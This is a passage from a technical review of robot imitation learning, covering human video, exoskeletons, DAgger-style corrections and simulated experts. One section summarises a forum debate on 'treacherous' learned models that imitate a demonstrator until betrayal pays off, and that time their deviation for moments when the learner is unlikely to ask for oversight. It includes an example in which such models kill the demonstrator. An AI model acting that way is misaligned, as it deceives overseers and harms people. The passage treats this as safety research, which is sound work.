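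Yuan and colleagues suspect that tracking errors and the difference between human and robot hands limit what robots can learn from human finger movements. That fits the replay results, where grasping was the weak point. But they also represented the hand by its fingertips, which Zheng and colleagues found unreliable, and had less than a tenth as much video. Whether finger skills improve with scale may depend on both the hand representation and the amount of video.

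### How much robot data remains

All of these projects still used robot data. Zheng and colleagues came closest to doing without it. They taught a robot to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and it scored 0.88 on average. The robot scored 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. But this worked only after an intermediate training stage on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras and covering 344 other tasks. Models trained without this stage, or without the large video set, failed.

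Kareer and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on robot data. They added 14 hours of human video to the training of π0.5, the household robot model mentioned earlier, and it helped only when the model had already trained on robot data from many scenes, tasks and types of robot. The video showed things missing from the robot recordings. For example, the robot had learned to put eggs into cartons, but only the people sorted them by colour. With the video, the robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, and its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%.

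Human video came first and still helped in *HumanScale* and *EgoScale*, but they used far more of it. A capable robot can learn what to do in a new situation from a few hours of video. With thousands of hours, a robot seems to learn some of the underlying movement as well.

### A saving that depends on an assumed price

*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) trained the network on paired clips of different people doing the same task. The network received one clip with its actions, plus the current frame of the other, and had to predict what the second person would do. Normally the network predicts the rest of a clip from its beginning, which it can do partly by relying on the room and camera staying the same.

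After pretraining on paired video and post-training on 253 robot episodes, a simulated humanoid succeeded in 68.3% of trials. The success rate was 51.2% when the same video was used without pairing, and 40.9% with no video pretraining.

Park and colleagues also conclude that human video improves a robot more cheaply than robot data does. They assumed, rather than measured, that an hour of robot data costs 8 times as much as an hour of human video, and tried ratios from 4 to 16. In scenes with changed objects and appearance, pretraining on all the human video gave 72.5% success. The largest robot set gave 49.0% and would cost about twice as much at a ratio of 8.

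The robot data cost twice as much in total as the human video and 8 times as much per hour, so there was a quarter as much of it. A quarter of the human video gave 45.0%, so the two kinds of data were about equally useful per hour. The saving from using human video therefore comes almost entirely from its lower price. There would still be a saving if robot data cost 4 times as much per hour, because the robot set would then cost about as much as all the human video and still do much worse, but there would be none if the two cost the same per hour.

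Lee and colleagues measured the human time required on four pick-and-place tasks. Converted videos alone matched 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task for about a third of the person-hours, not counting the conversion costs described in the previous section.

### Handheld grippers and exoskeletons

Some devices avoid most of the estimation while still letting people work without a robot. UMI, for example, is a handheld gripper that tracks its own movement. The person opens and closes the same kind of fingers that the robot has, so nobody has to estimate how far they are open from a picture of a hand. The gripper's camera has nearly the same view as one on the robot's wrist.

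These grippers still miss some of what teleoperation records. *TeleDex* points out that recordings made without a robot don't fully reflect a real robot's constraints. A person can make a movement that the robot's arm is too short or too slow to follow. The wrist camera also misses much of the scene, and the design is hard to adapt to hands with several fingers. Kareer and colleagues add that people can't work naturally while holding such a device. These limits may help explain why 25 teleoperated demonstrations beat 25 handheld ones by so much in *FOMI*.

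An exoskeleton deals with the constraints by copying the robot's arm. The one in *ExoGS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cost about $400 to build and has the same joints, proportions and limits as the robot. The operator moves it by hand while sensors record the joint angles, which give the gripper's position to within a millimetre on average. Ten volunteers with ten minutes of training unscrewed a bottle cap in 87% of attempts with the exoskeleton and in 17% by teleoperation.

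Better recordings did not always produce better policies:

| Task | Trained on exoskeleton data | Trained on teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 50% | 72% |
| Pick, place and close the lid | 48% | 64% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 24% | 8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the first two results to the images. The camera films a person wearing an exoskeleton, so they had to generate images showing the robot instead, and these did not quite match real camera images. One advantage of the generated images is that software can swap the objects in them. After such swaps, the robot succeeded in 76% of trials at placing objects that had never appeared in a physical recording, while the policy trained on teleoperation placed none. However, this kind of exoskeleton fits only one robot design, and the recordings contain angles but no forces.

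### Force, tracking and repetition

Video doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing. Lee and colleagues note that even a perfect conversion would reproduce only the shape of the hand, and they consider their own labels too inaccurate for jobs such as tight insertion. Post-training on teleoperated demonstrations can make up for some of this, because the robot has to grip firmly enough to finish the task. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on human video helped on all five tasks, including ones where grip matters, such as unscrewing a cap. Nobody has shown that such pretraining works for tasks that depend mainly on force.

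Better equipment can reduce tracking errors. *EgoDex* (2025) describes recordings from a headset whose calibrated cameras track every finger joint. But precise tracking doesn't seem to make up for a lack of variety. When Yuan and colleagues used EgoDex as their only human video, wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount of video from mixed sources. Part of that gap may be because the two runs used different robot data. Zheng and colleagues combined EgoDex with a much larger amount of noisy video, which seems a sensible compromise.

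Much footage is also repetitive or unusable. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours and kept roughly a tenth after filtering. The network learned more from clips that showed one complete action, with a detailed description, than from uncut recordings.

### When the estimated action is wrong

Training cannot distinguish a person's mistakes from errors in converting the video. Suppose the tracker places the hand a centimetre too high whenever a cup hides the fingers. Even if the person grasps the cup correctly every time, the recorded positions will be too high, and a network that learns them perfectly will miss the cup. Random errors partly cancel over many videos, but this error is always in the same direction, so more video from the same tracker only makes the robot repeat it more consistently.

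Lee and colleagues found that, during training, hand actions converted directly from video pushed the part of the network that chooses actions in a direction roughly perpendicular, and slightly opposed, to the direction teleoperated data pushed it. They suggest this conflict may explain why policies trained on the converted actions gained little on tasks without robot demonstrations.

A policy can also copy something the person did correctly but the robot can't do safely. People in Lee and colleagues' videos moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot, and the trained policy moved faster too. Slowing the videos to the robot's usual speed raised success on familiar tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%. At twice that speed, success fell to 57.1%.

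The usual test on held-back video may miss such faults, because the answers used for scoring come from the same tracker. The loss that Zheng and colleagues report has this weakness, although it followed robot performance closely in their experiments. Testing against real robot actions, as Ma and colleagues did, is safer. Before training, an engineer can also replay a sample of converted actions in simulation. Even with the better of Lee and colleagues' two methods, about three in ten replays failed.

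## Having the expert correct the learner while it acts

An expert who watches the learner act can show what to do after the learner's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely cover. The standard way to collect these corrections is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the 2011 paper that also gave the linear error bound described earlier.

### DAgger step by step

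1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the current policy control the machine, and store every state it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

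Suppose the robot arm from the earlier example has learned from 50 recordings, or 10,000 pairs, of a person placing a cup on a shelf. In the first round it makes ten attempts of 200 steps each. In several of them the gripper brushes the cup, which slides two centimetres to the right, and the fingers close where the cup had been. The person labels all 2,000 stored states, marking those after the nudge "move right, then close". The next policy trains on the combined 12,000 pairs.

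In the second round, the arm follows the cup when it slides, but now it sometimes grips too near the rim, and the cup tilts as it rises. Nobody could have corrected this mistake in the first round, because the arm never got that far. The person labels it "lower the cup and grip again", and the third policy trains on 14,000 pairs.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon H, at least one of the policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. Its error is only about 1/H higher than the lowest average error any single policy could have achieved on the data from all the rounds. So DAgger does not help much if no policy available to the learner can match the expert. The proof also requires a loss with a single lowest point, which neural network training does not normally have. In practice people run far fewer rounds than the proof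 requires, often just three or four.

In the original DAgger experiments, a person supplied the steering for Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A learner trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the person labelled one lap per round, about 1,000 images. The learner almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. At five images a second, 15 laps took about 50 minutes.

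The expert can also share control in the early rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. A cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped from further back and so its demonstrations never included getting free. DAgger largely fixed this, and worked slightly better when the program took half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, probably because the early data otherwise contained many pictures of Mario stuck in one place.

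### What the labels cost

A team can buy recordings in advance, but with DAgger the expert can only label states after the current policy has run, so the expert has to be available in every round. Gao and colleagues note that labelling every state also takes substantial effort. If each of the 2,000 states in the cup example took five seconds to label, the expert would spend almost three hours per round labelling attempts that lasted 200 seconds in total.

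Labelling while the machine moves is faster but awkward. Drivers normally turn the wheel, see the car respond, and then ease off. In DAgger the car follows the learner's steering instead, so the person has to keep choosing actions without seeing what those actions would have done. This is even harder with a robot arm that has seven joints.

Finally, DAgger has to let an unfinished policy act in the world. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle and no harm was done. When a robot drops a cup, someone has to sweep up and fetch another, and a car that leaves the road may hurt someone. These problems mostly disappear if the expert is a program and the learner is in a simulator, so DAgger is much easier to use with machine experts.

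### Letting the person take over

Robotics teams mostly use a variant called *human-gated DAgger*, or HG-DAgger. The person watches the robot, takes over the controls when it gets into trouble, and hands them back afterwards. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding robot, writes the person's decision as a gate g that is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The action carried out at time t is then

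$$a_t = g_t\,\pi_H(o_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

where π_H is the person, π_θ is the learner and o_t is the observation. Only the steps with g = 1 go into the training data. The person sees the effect of every action and can prevent most damage, but the learner gets no labels for mistakes the person did not notice.

*DeMaVLA* uses the share of time under human control to decide when to stop collecting data, since the robot needs fewer takeovers as it improves. This works only if the operator stays equally strict throughout, because a tired operator also takes over less often.

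In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot's old policy keeps computing actions while a person steers, and the system stores the difference between the policy's actions and the person's. One small network then learns to predict when a person would step in, and another learns to predict what adjustment they would make.

Whether to step in before or after a mistake is less obvious than it seems. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared the two on robot policies that had started from very few demonstrations. These are the success rates, in percent, after HG-DAgger training:

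| When the person stepped in | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Carrot task | Lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (original policy) | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| After the error | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 |
| Before the error | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| A mixture | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 |

Early corrections average 40% and late ones 37%. The entries are multiples of four, which suggests 25 trials each, too few to distinguish averages this close. A mixture of both averages 52%. Early corrections keep the robot out of trouble but contain few examples of recovery, so it makes sense that adding late ones would help. The corrections also led some robots to make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

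The result also depends on the training method. The paper's own method, which learns from preferences instead of copying the corrections, averaged 54% with early corrections but only 12% with the mixture, worse than the original policy.

People's corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. *Q-OIL* scored each action by how well the task could still go afterwards, and the person's action beat the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A learner that treats every correction as expert will therefore copy many actions that don't improve on its own.

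This problem is worse for robots with complicated bodies. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats takeovers as mixed in quality from the start. It also cites a finding that a robot hand can jump abruptly if the operator's hand is in a different pose from the robot's at takeover. *RoboPrompt* (2026) avoids full takeovers by having the person give occasional steering hints while the policy keeps control. On three physical tasks, including inserting bread and hanging a cup, training on the steered attempts raised success from round to round, and the number of hints needed fell or stayed about the same.

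### Letting the learner ask

If a person has to decide when to correct a robot, they have to watch it all the time. In *robot-gated* methods, the robot decides when it needs help, so the person can do something else between requests.

ThriftyDAgger, as Gao and colleagues describe it, requests the expert's help when a state is new to the robot or risky. It treats a state as new when several trained policies choose different actions, and as risky when a separate estimate gives the task a low chance of success. The engineer sets a threshold for each, and the method works only as well as the two estimates. If all the policies make the same mistake, they choose the same action and the robot continues without help.

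Frequent interruptions are tiring even when each one is short. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a fix that Hoque and colleagues proposed in 2021. The robot starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the estimate drops below a lower one. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

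Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, point out that asking late can also cause problems, since the robot may sit idle or fail irreversibly. They used records of past interventions to train a robot's policy for requesting help, taking into account how much each intervention had helped and how well the robot was progressing alone. In exploration missions, this reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without slowing down experts.

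### Gains and human effort on recent robots

Corrections add data, so some of their benefit might come from the extra data alone. *DreamVLA* (2026) controlled for this in simulation, with an automated expert and four humanoid tasks. One policy learned from 800 of the expert's own successful runs. Another started with 200 and got the other 600 from three rounds of DAgger.

| Training data | Success on each task (%) | Average (%) |
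|---|---|---|
| 200 expert runs | 0, 51, 59, 0 | 27.5 |
| 800 expert runs | 0, 54, 57, 0 | 27.8 |
| 200 expert runs, 600 from DAgger | 54, 60, 69, 18 | 50.3 |

Collecting four times as many ordinary demonstrations made almost no difference, while collecting the same number of runs with DAgger nearly doubled the average. Most of the gain came from two tasks where the offline policies never succeeded. On the other two, DAgger added 6 and 12 points.

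*Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger raised physical robots' average success from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. Separate recovery skills, used when the robot got stuck, raised it to 87.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

*Recova* also measured how much human control the robots needed. In a later 14-minute session with four stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11% of the combined time, or about 6 of 56 minutes. Teleoperation would have required human control for all 56. The 6 minutes exclude time spent watching the robots. If one person supervised all four stations, the session took 14 minutes of labour, still a quarter of what teleoperation would need.

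Corrections can also improve a policy that learned from people working without a robot. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a policy trained on recordings from people wearing sensors got only 6.8% of the way through two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. One round of corrections raised average progress to 50.7%, and a second raised it to 79.8%. As in the cup example, each round got the robot to later stages, where the next corrections could deal with new failures. Training on the whole corrected attempt worked better than training on only the moments of human control, which gave 69.8% average progress.

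Training on the final dataset without the original human recordings gave 73.4%, so by then most of the benefit came from the corrected robot runs. The recordings had still been useful for training a rough initial policy, because people found it hard to get successful robot runs on these tasks without one.

DAgger's advantage is less clear in *DexHiL* (2026), where a robot hand pulling out a tissue succeeded in 15 of 20 trials after offline training and in 16 after ordinary DAgger training. A version that gave the corrections extra weight succeeded in 19. With only 20 trials each, even the difference between 15 and 19 could be due to chance.

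Preparation can also take a lot of time. For the table-leg corrections described earlier, Zeng and colleagues had to mark by hand where the expert should step in. Because of this work, they tested only five of the settings they were comparing, fewer than in their other experiments.

### A learner that keeps several models of its expert

The robot-gated methods depend on thresholds, and nothing guarantees that a robot will ask for help before it does something terrible. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner and proved such a guarantee for it. They also dropped the DAgger proofs' assumption that the learner can restart the task any number of times. Their learner acts in a world that never resets, and its training never formally ends.

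The learner works as follows:

1. Before it starts, the programmer lists possible policies for the demonstrator, called models, and gives each a positive starting weight. The weights add up to 1. The list can be infinite, for example all programs that run in a reasonable time.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
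3. The learner ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
4. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

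The programmer chooses α, which controls how cautious the learner is. If four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, the first three are plausible and the fourth is not, because its weight is less than a tenth of the total. With α = 0.01, all four are plausible, and the learner asks the expert at least as often.

Suppose three models are plausible, and the choice is between gripping a cup by its handle and by its rim:

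| | Handle | Rim |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The learner grips the handle 60% of the time, grips the rim 20%, and asks the other 20%. If model 1 is the true one, the learner acting alone grips each part less often than the demonstrator would. This holds whenever the true model is among the plausible ones. If a fourth plausible model gave the rim a probability of zero, the learner would never grip the rim on its own, and it would ask 40% of the time.

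If model 1 is true, the demonstrator's answers to the learner's questions add 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the handle's total and 0.06 to the rim's, bringing them to 0.74 and 0.26. The learner is then slightly more likely to choose the handle than the demonstrator, who chooses it with probability 0.7. In general, asking with probability θ can make an action at most 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the demonstrator. These factors can multiply over many steps, so the guarantee depends on questions becoming rare.

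Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a made-up travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or about half a million, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste.

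In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a request from a client, so the learner asked on about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the true model and |A| the number of available actions. The true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w. The limit on questions is

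$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where θ_t is the probability of asking at step t. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million. The share of steps with a question would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the questions would never stop.

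If the true model stays plausible, the learner's own action probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's.

The main theorem is about bad events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within the first t steps if the demonstrator acts the whole time. When the learner is running, the probability that the event happens and the true model has stayed plausible is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

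This bound goes to zero as p does, so an event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting stays unlikely. The bound holds only if the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

However, the bound shrinks extremely slowly as p falls. In a small case with two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, p has to be smaller than about one in 10^34,000 for the bound to drop below 1 and rule anything out. The limit on questions is also very loose. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights, it is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum it limits could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

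The theorems therefore show that such a learner is possible in a world without resets, but don't provide numbers for a safety case. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest having the demonstrator make every decision at first, which would usually raise the true model's weight quickly.

### Whether the demonstrator is among the models

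michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. (This is the username of the paper's first author.) The title refers to a worry that training could select a model with goals of its own, which copies the demonstrator faithfully until betrayal pays off. The commenters call such models treacherous. Cohen's learner has a defence against them. When a treacherous model suddenly favours a harmful action, the true model still gives that action a low probability, so the learner will most likely ask.

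This defence fails if the true model is missing. The paper concedes that no computer model will match a real demonstrator exactly, and it leaves open what happens when the best model is only close. On the forum, Vlad Mikulik imagined using a group of neural networks as the plausible models. He noted that the networks might share the same odd errors and that perhaps none would resemble the demonstrator, but he still thought this safer than trusting a single network. Cohen agreed about the shared errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealised reasoning, in which the learner weighs every model.

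Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the post had assumed the problem away. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah explained that the weighing of models represented the training process, which could select a treacherous model. But he still doubted that anyone would train a powerful system this way. Ordinary neural network training searches for one good model and doesn't track the alternatives. Vanessa Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, and Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike.

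### How many questions it might take

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a case in which the learner must ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose there are N equally plausible models, and at nearly every decision a different wrong model disagrees with the rest. Each question then eliminates only one model, so the learner has to ask about N times. Christiano thought that for a realistic list of programs, the true model's starting weight could be less than 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

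Cohen accepted the arithmetic and added that the proven bound was even worse, but considered the case unrealistic. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary data, so the first few questions to the expert would eliminate large numbers of them. After that, only the treacherous models that predict well would matter. Many of these would probably deviate at the same especially valuable moment, so one question would expose them all. Christiano replied that competent treacherous models would avoid moments when the learner is sure to ask the expert, and would deviate when it is less likely to ask.

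In the same discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a better bound for a simplified case with two actions and models that never act at random. If the treacherous models have a combined weight of ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ, a modified rule needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about a hundred when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Christiano agreed that this settled the simplified case but saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. Asking one question every second since the Big Bang would total only about 2^59 questions.

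Christiano also objected to how much computation this method needs. It has to run every plausible model at every step, whereas efficient systems probably run one model most of the time.

### When nobody answers

The proofs assume that the demonstrator answers every question before anything else happens. That is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres each second it waits. Kosoy's sketch also assumed that asking can never make a safe situation unsafe, and she said this should be questioned. Christiano worried that many such systems might stop to ask at the same moment. An unusual event that makes one learner's models disagree could well do the same to other learners' models, just when people are busiest.

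Koen Holtman, another commenter, asked what would happen if the learner's first harmful action removed the person who answers. In his example there are ten billion equally weighted models, and all but the true one are treacherous. The treacherous models behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all recommend the same action, which kills the demonstrator. If α is one in ten thousand, only ten thousand models are plausible at a time, and the true one is probably not among them. The plausible models agree, so the learner takes that action without asking. Its later questions get no answer, and it gradually concludes that the demonstrator's policy was to do nothing.

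Cohen replied that a small enough α keeps the true model in the plausible set, so its disagreement would make the learner ask before taking the fatal action. Holtman accepted this for values of α below one in ten billion. The guarantee also implies that α is too large in Holtman's example, since α/w is a million and 1 − α/w is far below zero. But with α that small, all ten billion models start out plausible, and any one of them can make the learner stop and ask. To use a larger α safely, the programmer would have to give the true model more starting weight than the treacherous ones, and Holtman saw no workable way to do that.

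## Getting demonstrations from planners and trained agents

A program can replace the human expert in some physical tasks, so people don't have to record demonstrations or give live corrections, but someone has to obtain the program first. A motion planner is enough if a computer can solve the task from the shapes and positions of the objects. Otherwise, engineers can train an agent by reinforcement learning, which requires a place to practise and a reward for success. In a simulator, either kind of expert can also use privileged information, which the learner never sees, and this makes the expert easier to build but harder to imitate.

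### Planning in a copy of the room

A motion planner searches for movements that take the robot's hand where it needs to go without hitting anything. It has to know where everything is, so engineers used to build its simulated scenes by hand. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, start from a short video of the real workspace instead:

1. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional image of the room and finds the robot in it, which fixes the scale. It makes a model of each movable object from a few photographs.
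2. A language model translates the instruction into goals, so that "put the fruits on the plate" becomes On(banana, plate) and On(peach, plate). It can only choose from relations that the programmers have already defined.
3. The planner chooses an order of actions, then looks for grasps and collision-free paths that carry them out. It stops once 50 runs have succeeded in simulation.
4. Another program moves the objects to random new positions, shifts the hand movements to match, and keeps the runs that still work, about a third of them.
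5. The system replays those runs inside the image of the room to produce the pictures that the robot's cameras would have taken.

The physics covers only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface. Everything else in the room is purely visual, so the planner could move the arm through a desk lamp.

Preparation took 36 minutes for putting a block into a bowl and 95 minutes for putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Most of that went on the 50 planned runs. The fruit runs were 2.7 times as long, and the planner succeeded in only 62% of its attempts at them, compared with 100% for the block. Each further demonstration took a few seconds. If F is the preparation time, and a demonstration takes a person $t_h$ and the machine $t_m$, the machine becomes faster after

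$$N = \frac{F}{t_h - t_m}$$

demonstrations. Sato and colleagues put this point at 73 for the block and 168 for the fruit. Working backwards, each generated demonstration saved about 30 seconds (2,160 ÷ 73) on the block and 34 seconds (5,700 ÷ 168) on the fruit. They also say that a generated demonstration costs about a tenth as much as a teleoperated one, so the operator must have needed 33 to 38 seconds and the machine 3 or 4.

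These break-even points count demonstrations, and a generated demonstration teaches less. The researchers trained two robot models on each kind of data, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, and gave each policy 15 trials on the real robot:

| Task and model | Successes after 100 teleoperated demonstrations | Successes after 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Block, π0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Block, SmolVLA | 11 | 12 |
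| Fruit, π0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Fruit, SmolVLA | 4 | 1 |

The generated data did better by only a single trial in three of the four rows, so 1,000 generated demonstrations seem to have been worth about 100 teleoperated ones. If all 1,000 are needed, generating them is slower than teleoperation. At the rates above, it takes about 90 minutes for the block and 160 for the fruit, while an operator would finish the 100 teleoperated ones in 55 and 63. The method does save the operator's time, since a person only has to film the scene, calibrate the cameras and type an instruction.

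SmolVLA did badly on the fruit with either kind of data, and going from 500 to 1,000 generated demonstrations didn't help. Sato and colleagues report that the generated runs contain many needless wrist rotations and detours, left over from the random variation. A small model may have more trouble copying these movements, though the researchers did not test this.

### Two thousand episodes from one video

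Strong and colleagues get the movement from a person instead of a planner. Their system, published in October 2026, tracks a mug and a coffee machine through one video, then swaps in similar objects. There are 16 mugs and 9 machines in all, most of them generated from photographs. The system lines up the parts that matter for the task, such as the tray under the spout, so that every mug ends up in the right place on every machine. Once set up, it produces about 2,000 episodes in two hours.

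The variety of objects made a large difference. With recordings of just one mug and one machine, teleoperated data gave a success rate of 10–12% on a mixture of test objects, and generated data levelled off at 36–38%. With all the objects, 2,000 generated episodes gave 90%. Teleoperation with four mugs and four machines gave 62%, but the generated set covered more objects, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In a fairer comparison, where the robot had to stand a drill upright and both kinds of data covered the same four drills, the generated data did at least as well.

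The choice of simulator had a less expected effect. One simulator modelled the contact between fingers and mug properly but produced less realistic pictures. The other produced realistic pictures but moved the mug as if it were glued to the gripper. The first gave 62% and the second 90%. For a policy that steers by camera, realistic pictures seem to matter more than realistic contact, at least for setting down a mug. Strong and colleagues expect the missing contact physics to limit their method on tasks that depend on contact.

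### A teacher that sees too much

Suppose a mug is in one of two closed cupboards. In the simulator, the teacher reads the mug's coordinates and always opens the correct door. The student gets camera pictures of two identical doors, along with recordings in which the teacher opens each door half the time. The pictures don't show where the mug is, so the student can only learn to guess. When it guesses wrong, it faces an open, empty cupboard, which appears in none of the recordings.

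A program can correct the student live without taking up anyone's time. With DAgger, the student opens the left door, finds nothing, and receives the label "open the other one". It learns to search sensibly, even though the teacher never had to search. Song and colleagues found a similar advantage with the simulated walker, dog and humanoid described earlier. DAgger students did best on all three, and they learned faster than students trained by reinforcement learning on the same limited observations, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Students that learned only from recordings did about as well as the DAgger students on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

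Memory helps too, if the world is predictable. Suppose each observation has a chance δ of being misleading, and the student sees its last L observations and actions. For a relative of DAgger with unlimited data, Song and colleagues prove that the student's reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

where S is the number of possible states, H is the horizon and the total reward is at most 1. With δ = 0.001, 100 steps and 10,000 states, the second term is about 14 when L = 3, which guarantees nothing. When L = 6 it is about 0.01. What remains is the first term, which comes mostly from the opening steps, before the student has seen enough to know where it is.

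This guarantee fails in an unpredictable world. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid's movements, a longer memory did not help the DAgger students. It sometimes helped students that learned by trial and error, and these students did better than the DAgger students at the higher noise levels.

Another remedy is to change the teacher. As with the peg-insertion script described earlier, the expert that does the task best isn't always the best one to copy. A teacher with exact data on where its feet are can walk along the very edge of a ledge, but a student whose estimate is accurate only to within a few centimetres will fall off if it copies that. Song and colleagues trained teachers with extra noise in their movements, which encourages them to act alike in similar situations. The best teacher was one trained with more noise than the student would have to cope with. The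 gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

None of this teaches a student to look before it acts. If there were a gap between the cupboard doors, a person would look through it, but a teacher that already has the coordinates doesn't need to, so it won't demonstrate looking. The student has to learn from a reward that looking helps. In a hybrid method called asymmetric actor-critic, the privileged information goes only to a second network, which scores the student's actions during training. The student acts on what it can see, so it can learn to look first. Song and colleagues describe such hybrids as more resource-intensive than copying.

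### Twenty-five demonstrations and a hammer

If no planner can solve the task, the expert has to learn it. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues measured how much practice that takes and how much a few demonstrations save. They trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks. The simplest reward, given only for success, failed on three of them. A hand that moves at random never drives in a nail, for example, so it never gets a reward to learn from.

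Engineers can get around this by *shaping* the reward, which means also rewarding intermediate steps such as approaching the hammer. Alternatively, they can start with demonstrations. For three of the tasks, the researchers recorded 25 demonstrations by people wearing a sensor glove in virtual reality and trained a first policy on them by behavioural cloning. That policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then improved it using the success-only reward, plus an extra term that pulled it towards the demonstrations. The extra term shrank by 5% in each round of training so that the policy could eventually do better than the people.

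The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time it took to reach a 90% success rate:

| Task | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Success-only reward, 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | 50 | 6.1 |
| Move a ball | 98 | 5.8 |
| Open a door | 16 | 4.7 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 96 | 3.3 |

The left-hand column leaves out the work of designing the shaped rewards, which the paper calls laborious. A year later, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a smaller gain on physical hands, where 20 demonstrations roughly halved the learning time. The demonstrations helped even though people gave them by moving the robot's fingers slowly and not very well.

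People found it hard to turn the pen in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so Rajeswaran and colleagues trained an agent on a shaped reward for many rounds and recorded its demonstrations instead. The 3.3 hours therefore exclude the time spent training the demonstrating agent.

### Copying an agent that has practised

Copying an agent that can already do the job can be useful because such an agent often depends on inputs, like exact coordinates, that a general robot model doesn't use, and it may know only one skill.

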